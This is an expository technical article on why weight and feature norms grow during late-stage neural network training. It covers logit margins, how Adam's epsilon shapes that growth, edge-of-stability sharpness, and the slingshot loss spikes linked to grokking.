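# Growth of weight and feature norms as a cause of unstable training, and bounding the norms as a remedy

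## Norms, logits and what unstable training looks like

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that reduce a measure of error called the loss. A large network often gets every training example right, and engineers commonly keep training it after that. The weights then tend to keep growing, as do the vectors that the network computes from its inputs, and the loss occasionally jumps after a long smooth decline. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) connected the jumps with rapid growth of the network's last layer and recommended work on methods that prevent excessive growth. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced the jumps in experiments of this kind to rounding error in the computation of the loss. How much harm large weights do in themselves,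 and how much bounding them helps, depends on a few quantities that a reader can work out by hand.

### Features, classifier and logits

Take a network that sorts images into classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, divide it into two parts. All the layers before the last turn an input into a vector $h$, the features. The last layer, the classifier, holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$, and multiplies it with the features to give a score, the logit (most classifiers also add a constant per class, which changes nothing below):

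$$z_c = w_c \cdot h$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest logit. In a language model, the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary (words or pieces of words), and the output layer has one vector per token.

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the summed squares of its entries. The norm of a matrix is the same thing taken over all its entries. Since the product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, every logit has three factors:

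$$z_c = \|w_c\| \, \|h\| \, \cos(w_c, h)$$

A cosine never exceeds 1, so only the norms can make a logit arbitrarily large.

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss for one example is $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the correct class; it is zero only if the network puts probability 1 on the right answer. Suppose the features are $h = (3, 4)$, with norm 5, and class 1 is correct:

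| Class | Weight vector | Norm | Cosine with $h$ | Logit | Probability | Probability minus target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.73057 | −0.26943 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.26876 | 0.26876 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 | −3 | 0.00067 | 0.00067 |

The norm of the whole classifier is $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73057$, about 0.314. Doubling the features while keeping every direction fixed changes the logits to 8, 6 and −6, which raises the probability of class 1 to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.127. Doubling the classifier as well lowers the loss to 0.018. In neither case has the network learned anything new about the image. If class 2 had been the correct answer, the same doublings would have raised the loss, from 1.31 to 2.13 after the first, so larger norms reduce the loss only on examples that the network already classifies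 correctly.

Modern networks are overparameterised, which here means that they can fit every training example. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, after replacing its labels with random ones. A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each.

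### The logit margin and the zero-sum property

A single number sums up how confidently a network gets an example right. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, define the logit margin as the correct class's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the others:

$$m = z_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}$$

Write $S$ for that sum of exponentials. The probability of the correct class is $e^{z_t} / (e^{z_t} + S)$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{z_t}$ turns it into $1 / (1 + S e^{-z_t})$. But $S e^{-z_t}$ is just $e^{-m}$. The loss is therefore

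$$-\log p_t = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

In the example above $m$ is 0.9975, and the formula gives 0.314 again. At a margin of zero the correct class has probability one half and the loss is 0.693. For large margins the loss is almost exactly $e^{-m}$, so each further unit divides it by about 2.7. A margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.0067, and a margin of 10 gives 0.000045. Barron and colleagues use the logits 9, −9 and −9 as a test case, which has a margin of about 17.3 and a true loss of about 0.00000003. No finite margin brings the loss to zero, so even a network with perfect accuracy can reduce its loss by increasing its margins, which growing norms do.

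The gradient is the list of slopes that the optimiser uses to choose which way to move. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the probability that the network gives to that class minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The last column of the table lists these slopes. They always add up to zero (the zero-sum property) because the probabilities and the targets each add up to one.

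The gradients of the classifier's weight vectors also sum to zero. The gradient for class $c$ is $(p_c - y_c)\,h$, where $y_c$ is the target, so every gradient is a multiple of the same $h$, and the multipliers sum to zero. In the example the gradients are roughly (−0.808, −1.078), (0.806, 1.075) and (0.002, 0.003). An optimiser that simply moves along the gradient therefore never changes the average of the class vectors. A change in that average can matter only because computers round. In exact arithmetic, as Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, it shifts every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

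### Gradient descent, Adam and weight decay

Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its gradient $g$ times a fixed number $\eta$, the learning rate or step size:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A small gradient produces a small step whether it is exact or estimated.

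Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, behaves differently. For every weight it keeps two moving averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and at every step it moves each average part of the way toward the newest value:

$$u_t = u_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - u_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Both start at zero, so Adam corrects them for the first steps by dividing by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat u_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is

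$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat u_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Kingma and Ba recommend $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The first average therefore spans roughly ten steps and the second roughly a thousand.

The division makes Adam's step almost independent of the size of the gradient. If a weight's gradient stays constant at 0.01, Adam moves the weight by the learning rate at every step. If the gradient is a thousand times smaller, Adam still moves it by 99.9% of the learning rate. This stops only when the gradient is near $\epsilon$. A constant gradient of $10^{-8}$ gives half a learning rate, and $10^{-10}$ gives about 1% of one. This behavior matters a great deal after a network has fitted its data, when gradients become tiny. The second average also responds more slowly than the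 first, so after a long run of zero gradients, a gradient well above $\epsilon$ produces a first step of $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2 learning rates. Because every weight has its own divisor, Adam's updates to the classifier need not add up to zero even when the gradients do.

Weight decay is a rule that shrinks all weights a little at every step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write it as

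$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

In plain SGD, shrinking each weight by a small fraction at every step is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared norm of the weights to the loss. The two differ in Adam, which divides the penalty's gradient by a running average of past gradient sizes, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than they should. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore applied the shrinkage separately from the gradient, in a variant of Adam called AdamW. In common implementations, the fraction removed per step is the learning rate times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, AdamW multiplies each weight by 0.999 at every step, which would halve a weight in about 690 steps without gradient updates. Weight decay reduces norms but does not put an upper limit on them.

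### Sharpness and the size of a safe step

How large a step gradient descent can take depends on how strongly the loss curves. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, start from a parabola, $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} a x^2$, whose curvature is $a$ and whose slope is $a x$. One step gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta a x_t = (1 - \eta a)\, x_t$$

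The distance to the minimum shrinks only if $1 - \eta a$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature $a$ to be below $2/\eta$. Suppose the curvature is 20 and $x$ starts at 1, where the loss is 10. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.09, the limit is 22.2. Each step multiplies $x$ by −0.8, so $x$ overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it every time (−0.8, 0.64, −0.512), and after ten steps the loss is 0.115. With a learning rate of 0.11, the limit is 18.2. Each step multiplies $x$ by −1.2, so the swings grow (−1.2, 1.44, −1.728), and after ten steps the loss is 383.

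The curvature of a network's loss varies with direction. Sharpness is the largest curvature, which is the top eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full data set and found that sharpness usually rises until it reaches $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovers there. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, and so a limit of 200, the swings grew unnoticed after the crossing until the loss spiked some 215 steps later. The loss then resumed falling, though unevenly. So when real networks cross the limit, the loss typically shows a spike and a bumpy descent, instead of growing endlessly as it does on a parabola. Under cross-entropy, sharpness usually drops at the end of training because the loss is nearly flat where margins are large.

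The limit of $2/\eta$ applies to plain gradient descent. For Adam with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that the limit is $38/\eta$ and applies to the curvature after Adam's division. The raw curvature can keep rising because the divisor adapts to it. Thilak and colleagues showed that Adam without moving averages is certain to converge on a parabola only if the raw curvature is below $2\epsilon/\eta$. With the default settings, that is 0.00002, compared with 2,000 for gradient descent. A network above this threshold may still train without trouble, since the result only guarantees convergence below it. The result does show how strongly stability can depend on $\epsilon$.

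### Spikes, divergence and late-stage training

A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss during otherwise steady training. *K2-V2* (2025), from the Institute of Foundation Models, gives a working definition that counts a step as a spike if its loss is more than five typical fluctuations above the median of roughly the last 1% of the run. The institute's engineers train through narrow spikes and return to an earlier saved copy of the model only when a spike is wide, because wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's later performance.

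*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports both brief and lasting loss spikes in the training of a 375-billion-parameter model. At one step the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 and recovered immediately. In another case it climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps, which the engineers discarded. Near step 199,555 it jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When they resumed from a checkpoint at step 199,500, the loss spiked again in nearly the same place, and of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. The run got past this point only after they went back to step 196,000. This suggests that the problem was already present in the saved weights or the optimiser's averages. Chen and colleagues found something similar in much smaller models, where skipping the batches that triggered a spike only delayed the next one.

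Training diverges when the loss rises and does not recover. Divergence can start gradually. Chen and colleagues trained two 404-million-parameter models whose losses were almost identical for most of the run, until the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise steadily and never came back down.

Neither term implies a cause. A step too large for the local curvature produces a spike, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem whether spikes in large language-model runs arise this way. Those runs are also far from a perfect fit, since a loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.41 on the correct token.

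Late-stage training, which Papyan and colleagues call the terminal phase of training, begins when the network classifies every training example correctly. (They count from 99.9% accuracy on most data sets, since a few labels are wrong.) In this phase the loss is small but still positive, margins are large, and gradients are tiny. Thilak and colleagues recorded the norm of the classifier throughout training and saw a repeating cycle in this phase: the norm grew fast, then the loss spiked and the norm leveled off.

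Grokking is an abrupt rise in accuracy on unseen data long after a network has fitted its training data. The term comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which describes a small network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do so on the other half.

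## Before 2022: why norms keep growing, and why this looked harmless

Training can go on for hundreds of thousands of steps after a network has fitted its data, as in the grokking experiment, because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. Between 2017 and 2019, theorists worked out that under gradient descent the norm of the weights keeps growing during that time, without limit but very slowly, and that the classifier improves as the norm grows. Larger norms also seemed to make training steadier, because they flatten the loss and shrink the effective step size.

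### Why correct answers lengthen the weights

In the three-class example above, larger norms lowered the loss because the correct class already had the largest logit. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves that a small gradient step on the features of a correctly classified example increases their norm.

The gradient with respect to the features is $g = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,w_c$. Its product with the features themselves is

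$$g \cdot h = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, z_c = \sum_c p_c z_c - z_t$$

The last sum is the average logit, weighted by the probabilities. Let $d$ be the lead of the correct logit over its best rival. No rival exceeds $z_t - d$, so the average is at most $z_t - (1-p_t)\,d$, and therefore

$$g \cdot h \le -(1-p_t)\, d$$

This is negative whenever the example is classified correctly. The squared norm of the features after a step is

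$$\|h - \eta g\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\eta\, g \cdot h + \eta^2 \|g\|^2$$

which is larger than $\|h\|^2$, since the second term now adds to the total and the third is a square. In the example, $g$ is about (0.268, −0.269) and $g \cdot h$ is −0.273, just beyond the bound of −0.269. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 lengthens the features from 5 to 5.0056.

Training can change a network's features only through the weights that produce them, but it changes the classifier weights directly, and $g \cdot h$ also determines whether those weights grow. The gradient for class $c$ is $(p_c - y_c)\,h$, and the sum over classes of its dot product with $w_c$ is $g \cdot h$. When $g \cdot h$ is negative, a gradient step therefore lengthens the classifier as a whole. Misclassified examples can have the opposite effect, so every example is sure to push toward a longer classifier only when the network classifies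 all of them correctly.

### Logarithmic growth and the maximum margin

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out how fast the norm of a linear classifier grows on separable data, meaning data that some weight vector $w_*$ classifies without error. The last layer of a fitted network is such a classifier if its features have stopped changing.

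The weights in this setting can never settle. Moving a little further along $w_*$ always lowers the loss, so the slope is not zero at any finite point. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate does drive the slope to zero, which it can do only if the norm goes to infinity. For almost all data sets, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded and $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. Its direction is the maximum-margin solution, the one that keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. The closest examples determine the direction because they dominate the gradient. An example with a score of 5 contributes about 148 times as much as one with a score of 10.

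In one of their test data sets, the points closest to the boundary are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), plus their mirror images in the other class. This makes $\hat w$ equal to (0.5, 0.5), with norm 0.71, so the leading term has a norm of 4.9 after a thousand steps and 9.8 after a million. The loss falls like $1/t$, while the gap between the current direction and the best one closes only like $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the error in direction. Thilak and colleagues give the norm's growth rate as $t$ in their introduction and, correctly, as $\log t$ in their discussion of related work. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 monograph, restates the theorem and concludes that the limiting classifier is best described after normalisation, since only its direction converges.

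Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the norm rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The growth looks logarithmic, since the norm rose by similar amounts over two tenfold increases in training time, by 6.3 from epoch 200 to epoch 2,000 and by 7.2 from epoch 400 to epoch 4,000. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because a larger norm makes the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. Soudry and colleagues advised engineers to use the error, not the loss, to decide when to stop. On this reading, the growing norm was a by-product of a classifier that was still improving.

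Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero) have this property if they have no constant terms, and $L$ is then the number of layers. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is right, the norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$ and the loss falls like

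$$\frac{1}{t\,(\log t)^{2 - 2/L}}$$

With $L = 1$, these are the rates for a linear classifier. The norm of a deep network grows more slowly, but the output scales with the $L$-th power of the norm, so the margin still grows roughly like $\log t$ at any depth. The direction is guaranteed only to approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and in a deep network such a point may not have the largest possible margin.

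### How long it takes to reach a large margin

Barron and colleagues calculate that in 32-bit arithmetic the loss rounds to exactly zero at a margin of about 16.6. The optimiser strongly affects whether a training run reaches that margin.

Take one example, a single weight and a feature of size 1, so that the weight equals the margin $m$. The gradient has size $1/(1+e^m)$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when the margin is large. Each step of gradient descent adds $\eta e^{-m}$ to $m$, so $e^m$ increases by about $\eta$ per step, and

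$$t \approx \frac{e^m}{\eta}$$

For a margin of 16.6, $e^m$ is about 16.2 million, and dividing by a learning rate of 0.001 gives 16 billion steps. Thilak and colleagues trained for up to 500,000 steps at that learning rate, which would take gradient descent to a margin of only about 6.2. Longer features reduce the number of steps in proportion to their squared norm. If features and classifier grow together at equal norms, the number of steps falls by a factor of about $2m$, or 33 at this margin, to almost 500 million.

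Adam divides the gradient by its own recent size, so it moves the weight by $\eta g/(g + \epsilon)$, where $g$ is the size of the gradient. With $g \approx e^{-m}$, one unit of margin costs $(1 + \epsilon e^m)/\eta$ steps, and adding these up from zero gives

$$t \approx \frac{m + \epsilon e^m}{\eta}$$

As long as $\epsilon e^m$ is small, the time is proportional to the margin. The table compares the two optimisers at a learning rate of 0.001, with Adam's usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$.

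| Margin | Steps, gradient descent | Steps, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 22 million | 10,000 |
| 16.6 | 16 billion | 16,800 |
| 18.4 | 98 billion | 19,400 |
| 25 | 72 trillion | 745,000 |

The figures for Adam assume that its running averages keep up with the shrinking gradient. By default, the divisor averages over about a thousand steps, so it lags behind the gradient, and Adam takes two to three times as long to reach a margin of 16.6. This is still several hundred thousand times faster than gradient descent.

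Fast growth ends at a margin near $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which is 18.4 for Adam's default $\epsilon$. Beyond it, gradients are smaller than $\epsilon$ and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$. When Barron and colleagues trained with Adam and their corrected loss function, the margin passed 16.6 smoothly and levelled off near 18.4. The default $\epsilon$ therefore slows Adam down only after the margin has passed 16.6, where the ordinary 32-bit loss becomes zero.

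Rigorous results on linear classifiers agree with this estimate. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) sets $\epsilon$ to zero and proves that the loss falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates, so the margin grows at least in proportion to that sum. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) keeps a small positive $\epsilon$ and finds that Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient until gradients fall to about $\epsilon$, when the norm is of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. After that, the distance travelled grows only logarithmically.

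During its fast phase, Adam also moves toward a different solution, one that maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight rather than the norm. Theorists had already shown that adaptive optimisers of this type, with a positive $\epsilon$, eventually find the same direction as gradient descent, so the older theory seemed to apply to Adam. But Fan and Szepesvári show that the direction takes far longer to change than the step size. Soudry and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2017, when Adam did not reach the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs on a toy data set.

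Any method that compensates for vanishing gradients speeds up norm growth. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that more aggressive step sizes improve the rate of convergence to the maximum margin from $1/\log t$ to $\log t/\sqrt{t}$. Lyu and Li raised the learning rate of SGD as the loss fell while training a network on handwritten digits. The loss fell exponentially and was below $10^{-800}$ after 9,000 epochs, which implies margins above 1,800. Double precision would round a loss that small to zero. This suggests that large margins alone do not make training unstable.

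The two optimisers differ in the same direction in larger networks. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer image network on pictures of clothing with a learning rate of 0.01. Under Adam, the weight norm kept growing after the network reached 100% training accuracy, while under SGD with momentum it stayed level. Test error was similar with both.

### Vanishing curvature

Growing norms seemed safe partly because they flatten the loss. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$. It falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.0066 at 5, 0.000045 at 10 and 0.00000006 at 16.6.

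For a classifier with a single weight vector, the curvature with respect to the weights is $p(1-p)\,\|h\|^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $h$ is the feature vector. Longer features increase $\|h\|^2$, but they also increase the margin, which shrinks $p(1-p)$ much faster. With a feature norm of 5 and a margin of 5, the curvature is 0.17. Doubling the features raises the margin to 10 and cuts the curvature to 0.0045. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 is stable up to a curvature of 20, so the curvature falls further below the limit as the norms grow. Lyu and Li's theorems also hold for learning rates that rise roughly in proportion to one over the loss.

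The theory therefore suggested that the problem in late training was slowness rather than instability. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proved that training a two-layer linear network slows exponentially as the norm of the logits grows. From an unlucky starting point, training can stay near a poor solution for an arbitrarily long time.

Adam weakens this argument because it divides the curvature by the size of the gradient, and both shrink together. On one example, the curvature for the weight attached to feature $h_i$ is $p(1-p)\,h_i^2$ and the gradient has size $(1-p)\,|h_i|$. Their ratio is $p\,|h_i|$, which tends to $|h_i|$, not zero, as $p$ approaches 1. Over all the weights, the largest curvature after the division is about the sum of the $|h_i|$. For 128 features of size 1 that is 128, while the stability limit of $38/\eta$ is 38,000 at a learning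 rate of 0.001. Adam is still well inside the limit, but a growing margin doesn't move it further inside until the gradients are small enough for $\epsilon$ to dominate the denominator. With many examples the ratio can also be higher, because gradients can cancel while curvatures add up.

### Scale invariance and the effective step size

Normalisation layers rescale a vector to a standard size. The weights just before such a layer are usually scale-invariant, since multiplying them by a positive number changes nothing that comes after the layer. In that case $\mathcal{L}(cw) = \mathcal{L}(w)$ for every positive $c$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and two facts follow. The loss is flat along $w$ itself, so the gradient is perpendicular to $w$. And differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

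$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(w)$$

so weights that are $c$ times longer have a gradient that is $c$ times smaller.

Only the direction of such weights affects the network, so what counts is the angle by which a step turns them. This is about $\eta\,\|g\|/\|w\|$, the length of the step divided by the length of the weights. If $g_1$ is the gradient in the same direction at norm 1, then $\|g\| = \|g_1\|/\|w\|$, and

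$$\text{angle} \approx \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\, \|g_1\|$$

The effective step size is therefore $\eta/\|w\|^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of size 1 at norm 1, a step turns the weights by about 0.1 radians. At norm 10, a step at the same learning rate turns them by 0.001 radians. Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so the angle falls only in proportion to $1/\|w\|$, from 0.1 to 0.01 radians for the same tenfold growth.

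Under plain gradient descent, this works as an automatic brake. The step is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras

$$\|w - \eta g\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \eta^2 \|g\|^2$$

and the norm rises at every step, fastest when gradients are large. An overly large learning rate thus lengthens the weights until the effective step is small enough. The curvature falls as well, by a factor of $c^2$ for weights that are $c$ times longer. (It rises by the same rule when the weights shrink, so norms can also become too small.)

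Zhang and Louis built an extreme case of harmless growth. They compared two runs of SGD with momentum on a scale-invariant network. The first used a fixed learning rate $\eta_0$ and fixed weight decay. The second used a learning rate of $\eta_0\,\alpha^{-2t-1}$ at step $t$, for some $\alpha$ slightly below 1, and its weight decay changed over time to match. They proved that the second run's weights are exactly $\alpha^{-t}$ times the first's, so the two networks compute the same function at every step. The theorem covers $\alpha = 0.9995$ when the momentum is 0.9, the fixed learning rate is 0.1 and the fixed weight decay is 0.0005. After 10,000 steps, the second run's weights are then about 149 times larger than the first's, and its learning rate is about 22,000 times higher.

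The construction does not cover an ordinary classifier, because no normalisation layer follows it and its norm multiplies the logits directly. Many language models normalise the features just before the classifier. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that this removes the pressure on the norm of the features, but the classifier's own gradient still increases the classifier's norm. The argument that this growth was harmless therefore rested on vanishing curvature and on theorems about gradient descent. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues reported loss spikes under Adam that followed rapid growth of the classifier's norm, and pointed out that the analysis of Soudry and colleagues does not predict such spikes.

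## 2022: loss spikes that follow growth of the classifier

Thilak and colleagues at Apple published their study at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. Their main experiment uses the grokking task of Power and colleagues, division modulo 97. The network takes two numbers $a$ and $b$ as input and must output the number $c$ for which $b \times c$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ after division by 97. The 97 values of $a$ and 96 of $b$ give 9,312 equations. The network trains on some of them, and its accuracy on the rest, the validation data, shows whether it has learned the rule.

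The network is a transformer with 2 layers, 4 attention heads, 128-dimensional features and about 450,000 weights. The team trained it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, without weight decay, on batches of 512 equations. They set $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.98$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, so Adam's average of squared gradients spanned about 50 steps instead of the usual 1,000. They recorded the loss, the accuracy, the norm of the classifier and the relative change in each layer's features from one step to the next, $\|h_{t+1} - h_t\| / \|h_t\|$.

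### The cycle

Events came in this order:

1. Around step 300 the network reached high accuracy on the training equations. Its accuracy on the validation equations stayed at chance, and its validation loss fell at first and then rose.
2. Some time after the network had fitted the training data perfectly, the classifier's norm began to grow fast. The training loss stayed low and the features barely changed.
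3. The network misclassified some training equations, the training loss spiked, and the norm abruptly stopped growing.
4. The norm stayed on a plateau while the training loss fluctuated wildly and the features changed quickly. Validation accuracy often jumped at this point.
5. The norm started to grow again.

A single run usually went through several such cycles. Validation accuracy began to improve only after 100,000 steps, more than 300 times as many as the network had needed to learn the training equations.

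The growth in step 2 is expected under Adam. Thilak and colleagues had no satisfactory theory of step 3, so they did not formally define a slingshot and instead counted slingshots by how the curves looked.

They also measured how far the weights had turned from their initial direction. The classifier turned faster than the earlier layers. The earlier layers turned further in runs with slingshots than in runs without them, which fits the finding that features change mostly after a spike.

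### Networks, data and optimisers

Slingshots turned up in every kind of network that the team trained with Adam or AdamW.

| Network | Training data | Slingshots |
|---|---|---|
| 2-layer transformer | 18 algorithmic datasets | in all 18 |
| Vision transformer, 12 layers, 10 million weights | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | five clear cycles |
| Vision transformer, 12 layers, larger | all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images | several |
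| Convolutional network, with and without batch normalisation | 200 CIFAR-10 images | several |
| Fully connected network (MLP), 6 layers | 200 CIFAR-10 images | several |
| Deep linear network, 6 layers | 200 CIFAR-10 images | several |

The 18 algorithmic datasets cover only seven operations, such as addition and multiplication modulo 97, and otherwise differ in the share of each table used for training, from 50% to 80%. The small image sets let the networks fit their data quickly but are too small for good generalization, so those runs are evidence only about instability. The run on all of CIFAR-10 is more informative, because its test accuracy peaked in the epochs after a slingshot and was highest very late in training. Slingshots also occurred in the deep linear network, so they do not require nonlinear activation functions.

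Whether slingshots appeared also depended on the data. On an artificial task with eight classes, a fully connected network showed them only when the team embedded the low-dimensional data in a 128-dimensional space.

The optimiser made the clearest difference. Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, a close relative of Adam that divides the gradient by its recent size but doesn't average the gradient itself. They did not appear with SGD, full-batch gradient descent or Adagrad. Adagrad divides by the accumulated size of all past gradients, so its divisor never shrinks. The team ran SGD with momentum at three learning rates (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) for 1.5 million steps, three times as many as Adam, and saw neither slingshots nor grokking.

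SGD differs from Adam in two ways here: it lacks the division, and it increases the classifier's norm much more slowly. In the one-weight model of the previous section, SGD reaches a margin of about 14 after 1.5 million steps at the highest of these learning rates, with a momentum of 0.9 that makes the steps ten times larger. Adam passes 16.6 in fewer than 20,000 steps. The SGD runs may have stayed stable because their steps were harmless without the division, or because the classifier never grew as large.

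Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues, who attribute slingshots to rounding error, reran all the 2022 setups except the linear ones and found slingshots again, but saw none in ResNet18, a convolutional network they added. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the slingshot helps with learning*, describes a small network that learned to tell whether three particular bits in a string of 40 have an odd sum. Slingshots appeared with AdamW but not with plain Adam or without weight decay, although the main 2022 experiment used no weight decay. The post suggests that several instabilities may look like slingshots on a loss curve.

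### The epsilon sweep

Just before a spike, the loss and gradients are tiny, so $\epsilon$, the small constant in Adam's divisor, becomes important. Thilak and colleagues predicted that a sufficiently large $\epsilon$ would remove the slingshots, and they retrained the division network with three values of $\epsilon$. For comparison, the table also gives the highest curvature at which convergence is guaranteed in their quadratic example (below) and the number of steps the one-weight model needs to reach a margin of 16.6.

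| $\epsilon$ | Curvature limit | Steps to a margin of 16.6 | Result on division |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.00002 | 16,800 | most slingshots, earliest grokking |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.0002 | 18,200 | fewer slingshots, later grokking |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.02 | 179,000 | neither, after 500,000 steps |

The prediction came true, but the last two columns of numbers show that raising $\epsilon$ a thousandfold both relaxes the curvature limit and makes the classifier grow about ten times more slowly. The sweep therefore supports the claim that slingshots depend on how Adam treats tiny gradients, but it does not show why. Barron and colleagues later offered another possible explanation for runs with weight decay, where an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-7}$ or more stops the margin from growing before the 32-bit loss rounds to zero.

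There is also no value of $\epsilon$ that is safe in every setting. On the synthetic eight-class data, a network trained with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ did go through slingshots, and it had the best validation accuracy in that sweep.

On the same data, the team varied $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the decay rates of Adam's two moving averages. Some combinations gave no slingshots, but many did, including the one with both set to zero. With that setting, Adam keeps no memory of past gradients, and its update is $\eta\, g / (|g| + \epsilon)$, which never moves a weight by more than the learning rate. If slingshots do occur with both set to zero, they do not require oversized steps, but the attempt to reproduce this result in the LessWrong post failed.

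### Slingshots and grokking

In the runs without any regularisation, grokking went together with slingshots. In the epsilon sweep, only networks with slingshots grokked. The wider set of algorithmic tasks included some runs with slingshots and no grokking, but the plot of these results has no category for grokking without slingshots. When the team trained vision transformers on subsets of CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, the best test accuracy usually came after the first slingshot began, though it came earlier for some settings. They concluded that grokking happens almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots.

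The journal version, *The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2024), is slightly more cautious. Its abstract replaces "almost exclusively" with "predominantly" and drops "useful" from the 2022 description of an inductive bias as "surprising and useful". Its subtitle no longer mentions grokking. It keeps the two main claims, that grokking does not occur without slingshots and that no known optimisation theory accounts for slingshots.

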